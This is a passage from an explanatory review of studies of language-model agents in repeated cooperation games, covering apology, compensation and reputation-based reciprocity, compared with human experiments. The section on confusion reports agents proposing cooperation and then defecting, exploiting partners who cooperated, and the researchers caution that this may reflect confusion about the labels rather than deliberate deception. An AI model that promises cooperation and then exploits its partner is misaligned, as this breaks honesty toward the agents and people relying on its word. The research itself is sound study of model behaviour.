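| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 100% | 100% | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 36% | 43% | 14 of 30 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 60% | 3% | 30 of 30 |

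After a free apology, GPT-5.5 and Gemini offenders nearly always cooperated, so the main obstacle was getting the victim to forgive them. If these rates held in later rounds and every new offender apologised, two copies of GPT-5.5 would return to mutual cooperation after about 1.6 rounds on average, and two copies of Gemini after about 2.2. Mistral offenders, by contrast, often defected again, and Mistral victims seldom forgave them.

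After a one-sided defection, Claude's apologies predicted more cooperation from both players. The offender cooperated in 73% of trials with an apology and 41% without one, and the victim in 76% and 46%. After mutual defection, Mistral cooperated in 49% of trials when it apologised, despite promising cooperation, and in 94% when it did not. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised too consistently after defecting to allow this comparison.

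The agents also had to choose a reason for their decision from a list, but these reasons poorly predicted what happened next. When Claude offenders gave repairing trust as their reason, about 74% of trials led to mutual cooperation. When Mistral offenders gave the same reason, 23% of trials led to mutual cooperation and 49% to mutual defection.

### Does paying compensation help?

In 480 of the trials, an agent that apologised could also take over some of its partner's penalty points. For example, an offender with 0 penalty points could take 5 of the victim's 10, leaving both with 5. After a one-sided defection, Gemini took over an average of 5.0 points, GPT-5.5 4.4, Claude 3.7 and Mistral 3.5.

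Mutual cooperation followed all 29 paid apologies by GPT-5.5 offenders and all 8 by Gemini offenders, but only 3 of Claude's 14 and 1 of Mistral's 30. Mistral was the only model that paid after mutual defection, when neither side was more at fault. It did so in all 30 trials, and mutual cooperation followed in only 8.

The best evidence that payment may help comes from Gemini. In the other 22 trials, its offenders apologised without paying and then always cooperated, but only 4 of the victims cooperated. If payment made no difference, a split this uneven would arise by chance about once in 12,000 times. The offender's next move can't explain the split, since every offender cooperated. But the offenders chose whether to pay, so something else, such as the size of the penalties or the wording of the apology, may have influenced both the payment and the victim's response.

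The effect can't be confirmed for GPT-5.5, because its offenders failed to pay in only one case. With Claude, mutual cooperation was actually less common after paid apologies (3 of 14) than after unpaid ones (9 of 16), although a gap this large in that direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

Mistral's results show why the offender and the victim need separate measures. The offender paid compensation in all 30 trials and then cooperated in 18 of them, but the victim cooperated in only one of the 30. In 17 trials, the offender paid compensation and was exploited in the next round. The victim's failure to forgive was therefore a larger obstacle than the offender's conduct, though the offender defected again in 40% of trials.

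### Confused or unforgiving?

Some of Claude's and Mistral's defections may reflect confusion about the game. In the prompt, "Option A" meant defection and "Option B" meant cooperation, but both models sometimes described Option A as the cooperative choice. One Claude agent proposed, "Let's both play OptionA next and settle into cooperation," and both agents then defected. In the trials with compensation, all 30 of Mistral's victims apologised, recommended that both players choose Option A, and chose it themselves. The offender cooperated in 21 of these trials, so the victim exploited it, even though the victim may have been trying to make peace.

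An agent that mixes up the labels appears unforgiving even if it means to cooperate. Fontana and colleagues quizzed models on the rules before analysing their games, and a similar check could distinguish confusion from unwillingness to forgive here. The researchers warn against reading the mismatches as deliberate deception, but do not establish how many defections came from misunderstanding.

A defection is also harder to interpret in the "harsh" version of the penalties. In this version, mutual cooperation gives each player a penalty of 5, mutual defection gives each 8, and a one-sided defection still gives the victim 10 and the offender nothing. Two players who take turns defecting therefore average a penalty of 5 each, the same as if they always cooperated, so a victim that defects in the next round may be taking its turn. After apologising, Claude cooperated much less in this version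 than in the other two, and in some messages it described the defections as a way to balance the penalties. Combining the versions may therefore understate its willingness to restore a fair arrangement.

Each trial also ended after one further move, so the results can't distinguish tit-for-tat from grim trigger, since both answer exploitation with a defection. The 18 Gemini victims that retaliated after an unpaid apology might have cooperated a round later. The trials don't show whether an offender that apologised and cooperated would exploit the same victim again. Each model met only copies of itself, so GPT-5.5's perfect record after paid apologies may not extend to a partner such as Mistral, whose victims almost never responded to payment.

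## Does reciprocity hold when partners change and only a record is known?

The repairs described so far, such as an apology followed by cooperation, happen between two players who meet again, but many players meet only once. A tourist who hires a guide on the last day of a holiday can't reward or punish him later, but other tourists can if they learn how he treated her. Indirect reciprocity means treating a partner according to how that partner has treated others. Direct reciprocity relies on a player's own memories of a partner, while indirect reciprocity relies on the collective memory of a group (*The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*).

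Suppose helping costs the helper $2 and is worth $4 to the recipient, and everyone gives and needs help equally often. Helping now pays off only if it raises the helper's chance of receiving help next time by more than 50 percentage points, since 0.5 × $4 = $2. A reputation system therefore works only if players help people with good records much more often than people with bad ones. Players must also recognise when a refusal was justified, or those who refuse to help a cheat will get bad records themselves.

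### Image scoring and standing

Image scoring judges players only by whether they help. In Nowak and Sigmund's version, a player gains a point for each act of help and loses one for each refusal, and others help only players with a positive score. Standing, a rule from the economist Robert Sugden, also considers the recipient's standing. Everyone starts in good standing and loses it only by refusing to help someone in good standing.

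Image scoring and standing differ in how they judge a player who refuses to help a cheat. Ben has refused everyone who needed his help, and Ann now refuses Ben. Under image scoring, she loses a point, so Carl, who meets her next, may refuse her. Under the standing rule, her refusal was justified, so Carl should help her. Punishing Ben can therefore cost Ann money under image scoring, because she saves $2 by refusing him but loses $4 if Carl then refuses her. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Roberts, 2015) describes this as a dilemma, since withholding help from a player with a low score harms one's own reputation, but giving to defectors erodes cooperation.

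### How people judge a stranger's record

People use records of how others have behaved when deciding whom to help. Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, describes an experiment that he and Claus Wedekind ran with eight groups of ten Swiss students. Each student played six times as donor and six times as receiver. A donor could give 2 francs, in which case the receiver got 4. Donors knew that the receiver would have no chance to repay them, but they could see all the receiver's earlier decisions. In seven of the eight groups, the receivers who got money had higher image scores on average than those who got nothing.

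Either rule could produce this result, so Milinski and colleagues designed a second experiment, published in 2001, in which the rules make different predictions. Each of 23 groups had six ordinary participants and a seventh player secretly told to refuse every time. The researchers looked at how others treated participants who had refused this player. Others refused these participants almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts. These participants also refused other people less often, as if to make up for the lost points, which they would have had no reason to do if they expected others to judge by standing.

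In 12 of the groups, participants also received information about whom each player had helped or refused. This information had no obvious effect, but this was a weak test of whether people can use it, because everyone had already watched all the earlier interactions.

Theorists have found standing rules more successful than scoring in most cases, so the preference for scoring needs an explanation. Milinski suggests that standing rules require too much information. To decide whether Ann was justified in refusing to help Ben, Carl must know whether Ben was in good standing, which may depend on whether Ben's own refusals were justified, and so on. If Carl has a 90% chance of knowing about each interaction and must trace five of them, he can judge Ann only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Under scoring, Carl can miss a few interactions and still see that a player with a score of +15 has a positive score.

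People also cooperate more when they know others will learn of it. In another experiment that Milinski describes, participants alternated between a public goods game and a game of indirect reciprocity under the same pseudonym. Contributions to the public good stayed high until the researchers announced that only public goods rounds would follow, and then collapsed. In a later version, each participant had two pseudonyms and contributed much more under the one that carried over to the other game.

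The record does not have to be exact to influence how people act. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites an experiment by Sommerfeld and colleagues in which people acted on gossip from third parties even when it was unreliable.

### A different kind of indirect reciprocity

Tewolde and colleagues compare their results for models with a human experiment, *Direct versus Indirect Reciprocity* by Dufwenberg, Gneezy and colleagues (2001), and report that people tended to give more under indirect than under direct reciprocity. But the experiment, a variant of the trust game, treated indirect reciprocity as "rewarding someone else", meaning that a player who has received a kindness passes it on to a third person, whose record doesn't matter.

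*Measuring Indirect Reciprocity* uses two versions of a proverb to separate the two kinds of indirect reciprocity. The first is "if I scratch your back someone else will scratch mine", which is how a reputation works. The second is that you scratch someone else's back because I scratched yours. The paper lists Dufwenberg and colleagues' work among studies of indirect reciprocity without a strategic motive, and calls the results of such studies generally inconclusive. Dufwenberg and colleagues' experiment therefore can't establish that people cooperate more through reputations than with a fixed partner. The Swiss experiments are the better human comparison for models that must judge a stranger's record.

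### Models that see only a record

Tewolde and colleagues tested indirect reciprocity with the same six models, four games and 80% chance of another round as in their repeated games, but drew new partners at random every round. They told each model in the prompt that future partners would see its moves. With the short record, a model saw its partner's last three rounds. With the extended record, it also saw the histories of that partner's earlier partners, and of those partners' partners. It could then check whom a partner had defected against, which is necessary for judging a partner by standing.

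The scores below use the same scale as before, on which 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates.

| Game | Fixed partner | Changing partners, short record | Changing partners, extended record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Trust game | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Public goods game | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
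| **Average** | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated about 77% of the time with a fixed partner and 41% with changing partners and a short record. These rates are the same as the models' scores because, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, each cooperative move adds the same amount to the pair's total. In the traveler's dilemma, records did not raise the models' score above the 0.06 they got when they played only once.

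Part of the shortfall arose before any record existed. In the first round of the traveler's dilemma and the public goods game, the models other than Gemini undercut their partner or contributed nothing in 50% to 100% of cases, so there was little good conduct for a reputation system to reward.

The models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round, but they did not reward cooperation in the same way. They cooperated less often with a partner that had cooperated than with one that had no record yet. In their written reasons, the models mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions in 58% of decisions and hardly ever mentioned reciprocity.

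This comparison has a weakness, because partners without a record appear only in the first round. By the time partners have records, the model's prompt also lists any earlier defections against it. The model may cooperate less because of those defections, not because it gives too little weight to a good record. A partner that cooperated last time may also have defected in one of the two rounds before that. Showing a model good records and blank ones in the same round, after the same history of play, would separate these explanations.

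Confusion about changing partners can't explain everything either. Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt, in which a player does best by cooperating if the partner cooperates. Steady cooperation earned 5 points a round. The models averaged 3.67 points when they played once, 4.79 with a fixed partner, and 4.96 with changing partners and a short record. So they cooperated almost perfectly with changing partners when they had nothing to gain by exploiting a cooperator.

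### How such a pattern starves a reputation system

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma costs a player 1 point and gives the partner 2. If the next partner looks only at the last move, cooperating pays off when

0.8 × 2 × (p − q) ≥ 1, which gives p − q ≥ 0.625.

Here p is the probability that the next partner cooperates after seeing a cooperation in the record, and q is the probability that it cooperates after seeing a defection. If players defect against 90% of partners whose last move was bad (q = 0.1), they must cooperate with at least 72.5% of those whose last move was good. The threshold is lower if partners also consider older moves, but a good record must still bring some benefit. If it brings less than a blank record, a player would do best to discard its record and return under a new name, however it had behaved.

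Treating defectors harshly causes a second problem when players can't tell why someone defected. Suppose one player always defects, and every other player cooperates with a partner whose last move was to cooperate and defects otherwise.

1. A player with a clean record meets the permanent defector and refuses to cooperate, which leaves a defection in that player's own record.
2. In the next round, this player meets someone with a clean record and cooperates, which clears the record. But the new partner sees only the earlier refusal, so it defects and now has a bad record itself.
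3. The same thing happens to that partner a round later. Meanwhile the permanent defector has met somebody else and started another chain.

When two players with bad records meet, both defect and their records stay bad. The number of bad records therefore never falls, and it rises whenever the permanent defector meets someone with a clean record, until everybody is defecting. Under the standing rule, the first refusal to cooperate would have counted as justified, and bad records would not have spread.

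Forgiveness can limit the damage without any information about motives. If players cooperate with a share q of partners with a bad record, each bad record produces only 1 − q new ones on average. In a large group with one permanent defector, the number n of other players with a bad record settles where

n = (1−q)(n+1), which gives n = (1−q)/q.

At q = 1/3, two honest players have a bad record at any time. The number rises to four at q = 0.2, the most forgiving end of the range that Tewolde and colleagues report, and to 19 at q = 0.05. At q = 0, it grows until it includes everyone. These figures assume that players always reward a clean record, but the models did not always do so. The low forgiveness rates of recent models may do more harm among strangers than in a pair, because a defection among strangers also affects players who had no part in it.

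Cooperating did not seem to raise a player's score in the public goods game. A player who never contributes earns at least 1 point a round. With the extended record, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning earned only 0.95, so it lost more points by contributing than it gained from the other players' contributions. Qwen3-30B earned 1.15 and GPT-4o about 1.12, although both often contributed nothing in the first round.

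In the prisoner's dilemma, the ranking of models is too unstable to interpret. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning had the lowest average score of the six models with an extended record of three rounds (1.09 points), but the highest with a record of two rounds (1.89).

### Why more information did not help

In theory, the extended record should have been better. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium with it if δ is high enough. Their proof uses a version of standing and requires the complete history, so that players can work out everyone's standing from the first round, but the models saw only three rounds. They had much of the complexity of standing without all the information it needs. Milinski suggests that the same difficulty led people to prefer image scoring.

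The extended record also grows quickly. In a two-player game, the short record lists three past games for each player. The extended record adds four earlier games, played by those partners or their own partners, for a total of seven entries per player. With a window of four rounds, there would be 15. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the additional information, or the way they wrote it down, did more harm than good.

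Low forgiveness is another possible explanation. Each game in the record contains two moves, so three games contain six moves and seven games contain up to 14, although some may be duplicates. If 10% of all moves are defections, six moves include at least one defection 47% of the time, and 14 different moves do so 77% of the time. A model that reacts strongly to any defection in the record, even one by a partner's former partner, would therefore defect more often when given the longer record. If it instead used the longer record to excuse justified refusals, it would become more cooperative.

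However, the evidence that more information hurts is uneven. Almost two thirds of the difference between the two averages comes from the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma the difference was small, and it disappeared when agents saw only two past rounds (0.49 with the short record and 0.54 with the extended one). Showing more rounds didn't steadily reduce cooperation either. With the extended record, cooperation was 0.36 for three rounds and 0.41 for four.

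Tewolde and colleagues also found more cooperation when the chance of another round (δ) was lower, which they call counterintuitive. With the short record, the prisoner's dilemma score fell from 0.54 at δ = 0.7 to 0.41 at 0.8 and 0.32 at 0.9. The extra weight they give to early rounds may explain much of this. The first round has about 30% of the weight at δ = 0.7, 21% at 0.8 and 13% at 0.9. The models cooperated most readily in the first round, when their partners had no record, so a lower δ could raise the score even if the models made the same moves.

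### Gossip and the choice of partner

Through gossip, an agent could explain a refusal that a bare record only lists. Ann could tell the others that she refused Ben because he refuses everyone. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) tests self-interested language-model agents that comment publicly on one another. They play a version of the donation game that randomly pairs a donor with a recipient each round. No pair meets twice, so a recipient can never return the donation, and a self-interested agent has reason to donate only if others will treat it better for doing so.

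*The Reciprocity Gradient* points out that language models have already learned from human text what praise and blame mean, so such experiments measure only what gossip adds for agents that can already reason about reputations. To see whether reputations can arise without this knowledge, the paper starts with untrained networks that learn only from their payoffs and can send each other just a single number with no agreed meaning.

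Whether players can choose their partners also matters. Tewolde and colleagues assigned partners at random, so a model that met a partner with a bad record had to play with it, and refusing to cooperate went into the model's own record. Customers in a market can go elsewhere. In Roberts's mathematical model, image scoring with random pairs leads to cycles of cooperation and defection, but cooperation is almost complete when players can choose whom in their group to help. Models that handle an assigned partner badly might therefore do better in a market where they can avoid cheats, provided they seek out partners with good records.

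### Changing partners without a record

If players have neither a fixed partner nor a record, they can expect no later reward for cooperating. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) tested five small open models in this situation. The games lasted 100 rounds, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the moves were labelled with colours. In one condition, the model played the same partner throughout and saw the history. In the other, the researchers told it that its opponent would change and gave it no history of that opponent. The human figures come from an earlier experiment with 92 people in the first condition and 96 in the second.

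| Share of cooperative moves | Fixed partner | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Phi Mini MoE | 28.0% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |

People cooperated about half as often when their partners changed. No model matched both the human cooperation rates and this drop. Gemma had the largest drop of any model, at only 5 percentage points. Falcon 7B cooperated more than 87% of the time in both conditions. Phi's two rates were close to the human ones but reversed, so it cooperated more with changing partners, as did Llama 3.1 8B.

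The high rates may not reflect generosity, because the prompt always listed the cooperative colour first and some models may have simply repeated the first option. Qwen earned exactly 300 points with its fixed partner, so the partner also cooperated in every round and Qwen never had to respond to a defection. The prompt also told the models to act as human decision-makers with limited ability to compute the best strategy. These models are far weaker than the ones Tewolde and colleagues tested, and their lack of response to changing partners may not carry over to stronger models.

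### Similar totals from different rules

A group of models can cooperate about as often as people do even if no model in it behaves like a person. Under the formula used earlier, a group whose members all have p = 0.5 and q = 0.25 settles at a cooperation rate of 0.25/(0.5 + 0.25), or one third. A group with p = 0.9 and q = 0.05 settles at 0.05/(0.1 + 0.05), also one third, but its members reciprocate cooperation much more reliably and forgive defection far less often.

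Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, found a mismatch of this sort when they repeated a large human experiment with models. Around 600 players in a network each chose one move per round to play against all their neighbours. The network was either a lattice, where everyone had four neighbours, or an uneven network, where the number ranged from 2 to 16. The neighbours either stayed the same or changed every round. Two cooperators earned 7 each, and a player who defected against a cooperator earned 10. A player facing a defector earned nothing, whether they cooperated or defected.

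The researchers first tried nine open models on the lattice and selected Llama 4, which came closest to the human cooperation rate. The table gives the average rate for people and for Llama 4, followed by the standard deviation between individuals in percentage points.

| Network | Neighbours | People, average | Llama 4, average | People, spread | Llama 4, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | Fixed | 36.8% | 29.1% | 17.0 | 6.9 |
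| Lattice | Changing | 29.2% | 23.8% | 20.9 | 4.7 |
| Uneven | Fixed | 40.5% | 31.4% | 15.8 | 14.8 |
| Uneven | Changing | 32.2% | 36.1% | 20.9 | 8.9 |

Humans and Llama 4 had fairly close average levels of cooperation, and in both groups cooperation fell early and then levelled off. Part of this agreement comes from choosing the model that fitted best, since the other models cooperated at very different levels. Changing the neighbours lowered human cooperation by about 8 percentage points in both networks, but it lowered Llama 4's by 5 in the lattice and raised it by 5 in the uneven network.

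Llama 4 resembled people less at the level of individual players. Some people cooperated in most rounds and others hardly ever, but in three of the four conditions the copies of Llama 4 were much more uniform. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also measured how the chance of cooperating depended on a player's own last move and on how many neighbours had just cooperated. In the lattice with fixed neighbours, Llama 4's cooperation rates differed from people's by an average of 39 percentage points after cooperating and 22 points after defecting. After a defection, having more cooperative neighbours changed Llama 4's chance of cooperating in the opposite direction to people's.

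Some people in the original experiment may have played at random, so the researchers replaced a fifth of the Llama 4 agents with players that chose randomly. The average gap after cooperation shrank from 39 to 25 points, so random play may account for part of the difference between the groups.
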